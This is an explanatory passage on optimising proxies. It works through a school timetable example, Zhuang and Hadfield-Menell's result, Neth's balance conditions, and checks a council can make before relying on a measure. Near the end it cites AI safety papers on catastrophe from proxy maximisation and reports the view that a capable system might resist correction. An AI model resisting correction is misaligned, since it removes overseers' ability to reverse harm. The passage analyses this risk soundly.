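The best timetable gives each subject 10 hours, which brings both to about level 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A school that maximises reading spends 19 hours on it. Reading reaches level 4.25 and music falls to level 0, so the total is only 4.25.

Whether that is worse than before depends on where the school began. Suppose it started at level 3 in both reading and music, which takes 16 hours. It first gives its 4 spare hours to reading, then takes time from music.

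| Hours of reading | Hours of music | Reading level (proxy) | Music level | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The reading level rises at every step, so it doesn't show when the true value begins to fall. A school that started at level 2 in both subjects, with a total of 4, would end up with the same timetable and be slightly better off than before.

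Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if maximising the proxy leads to a stable result, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If music were above its minimum, the school could move a few minutes to reading and raise the proxy further, so the proxy wouldn't be at its maximum. The proof assumes that every feature takes resources that could go to the measured ones. It wouldn't apply if music lessons improved reading enough to make up for the time they take from it.

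The same reasoning applies to a proxy that isn't part of the goal at all, such as applications per place. Once a head teacher sets out to maximise applications, money spent on teaching could go on advertising instead. This explains why a correlation between a proxy and a goal can disappear when people try to maximise the proxy, even if the correlation was real.

Measuring more features helps less than one might hope. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, maximising those two eventually makes the total value of all four lower than at the start.

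### Neth's two conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state that the harm has no limit if, ignoring the minimum level of each feature, the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set. Optimizing the proxy can then cause any amount of harm if the minimum is low enough. Suppose music could fall below 0 because pupils came to hate it. Lowering music from 0 to −10 would free almost one hour a week and raise reading by about 0.07, but the total would fall from 4.25 to −5.68.

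Neth objects that this depends on how low the minimum is. If music can't fall below 0, the minimum prevents most of the damage, and a school that began at level 2 in both subjects still gains. He also objects that the condition rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible score, although proxies can clearly do harm even when value has a lower limit.

He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best overall, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

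Minimal Balance holds for the school wherever it starts, because the best timetable includes plenty of music. Actual Balance depends on the starting point. With music at its minimum, the school can reach a total of at most 4.25. That is worse than a starting total of 6, so Actual Balance holds there, but better than a starting total of 4, so it fails there.

Neither condition requires an exact number for the value of an education. Actual Balance requires only that people can judge some states better than others, and Minimal Balance requires only that they can judge which states are best. Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for an ordinary school but less so in an emergency. A town with no clean water could ignore almost everything else for a while to get it and still be better off.

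Each condition corresponds to a kind of loss. Ideal proxy loss, introduced earlier with the three schools, is 6.64 − 4.25 here, or about 2.40. Actual proxy loss subtracts the same 4.25 from today's total instead of the best one. It is 1.75 for a school now at level 3 in both subjects and −0.25, a small gain, for one at level 2 in both.

If finding and pursuing the true goal would reduce the school's result by the equivalent of 1 point, it would end up with 5.64, which is much better than 4.25. But a school that starts with 6 would do better by not changing its timetable. Someone who compares the proxy only with the ideal can miss that option.

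All this describes where maximising a proxy ends, but not how long it takes to get there. Suppose the school has used up its spare hours and moves one hour a year from music to reading. It will be better off than at the start for three years, back where it started in the fourth, and worse off from the fifth. A head teacher who leaves after three years will have improved the school by pursuing a flawed proxy. Neth accepts that his results can't predict how fast the decline will be without further assumptions about how people raise the proxy.

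Limiting how far anyone can push a proxy may be as useful as improving it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But however little information people can provide, some proxy exists that would let an agent with limited enough capabilities improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't tell a designer which proxy to use or how much to limit the agent's capabilities.

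Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimising a proxy starts to harm the true goal, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on how hard they optimise. They also think that, without such a limit, this harm is plausibly the default. The school example supports their first point, since its reading scores don't show when the harm begins. Their claim about the default is harder to accept, because even a crude proxy can help when its errors are light-tailed or the starting point is poor. Their strongest reason for caution is that a highly capable system might resist correction, so people might notice the harm but be unable to reverse it.

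### Checks before relying on a proxy

Suppose a council has to close one of its 12 libraries and plans to choose the branch that lends the fewest books. It could first check other reasonable measures, such as visits and loans per opening hour. If they all put the same branch last by a wide margin, there is no point arguing about how to weight them. The council should still ask what all three might miss, such as a librarian who spends hours helping a few people apply for jobs.

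If the measures disagree, the council should look closely at the branches near the bottom, because learning more about the busiest branch won't affect the decision. It should also investigate any figure that looks extreme, because a branch that seems to have lost half its borrowers may have had a broken scanner for six months.

Evidence from before the council used loans to make decisions may not apply afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a correlation between a proxy and a target doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. They recommend testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use. The council could ask librarians how they would raise their loan figures if their jobs depended on it. If the easiest way is to have friends borrow many books, loans are a poor basis for deciding each year which branches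 to close, even if they are good enough for a single decision that nobody expected.

The council should also list what competes with lending for staff time and money. If it can't measure the value of something on that list, it may still be able to set aside time and money for it. The school in Neth's example could reserve 6 hours a week for music and then maximise reading. It would reach a total of 6.39, close to the best possible 6.64, without measuring music. This works only if the school spends those hours on real music lessons, so someone has to visit the lessons occasionally.

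Finally, the council should decide in advance what would make it stop using loan figures, and who has the authority to stop. An annual survey of residents could provide evidence that doesn't depend on lending. If the council also leaves a few branches out of the scheme, it can compare them with the rest to help tell whether a fall in satisfaction comes from the loan targets or from something else, such as cuts to the buses.
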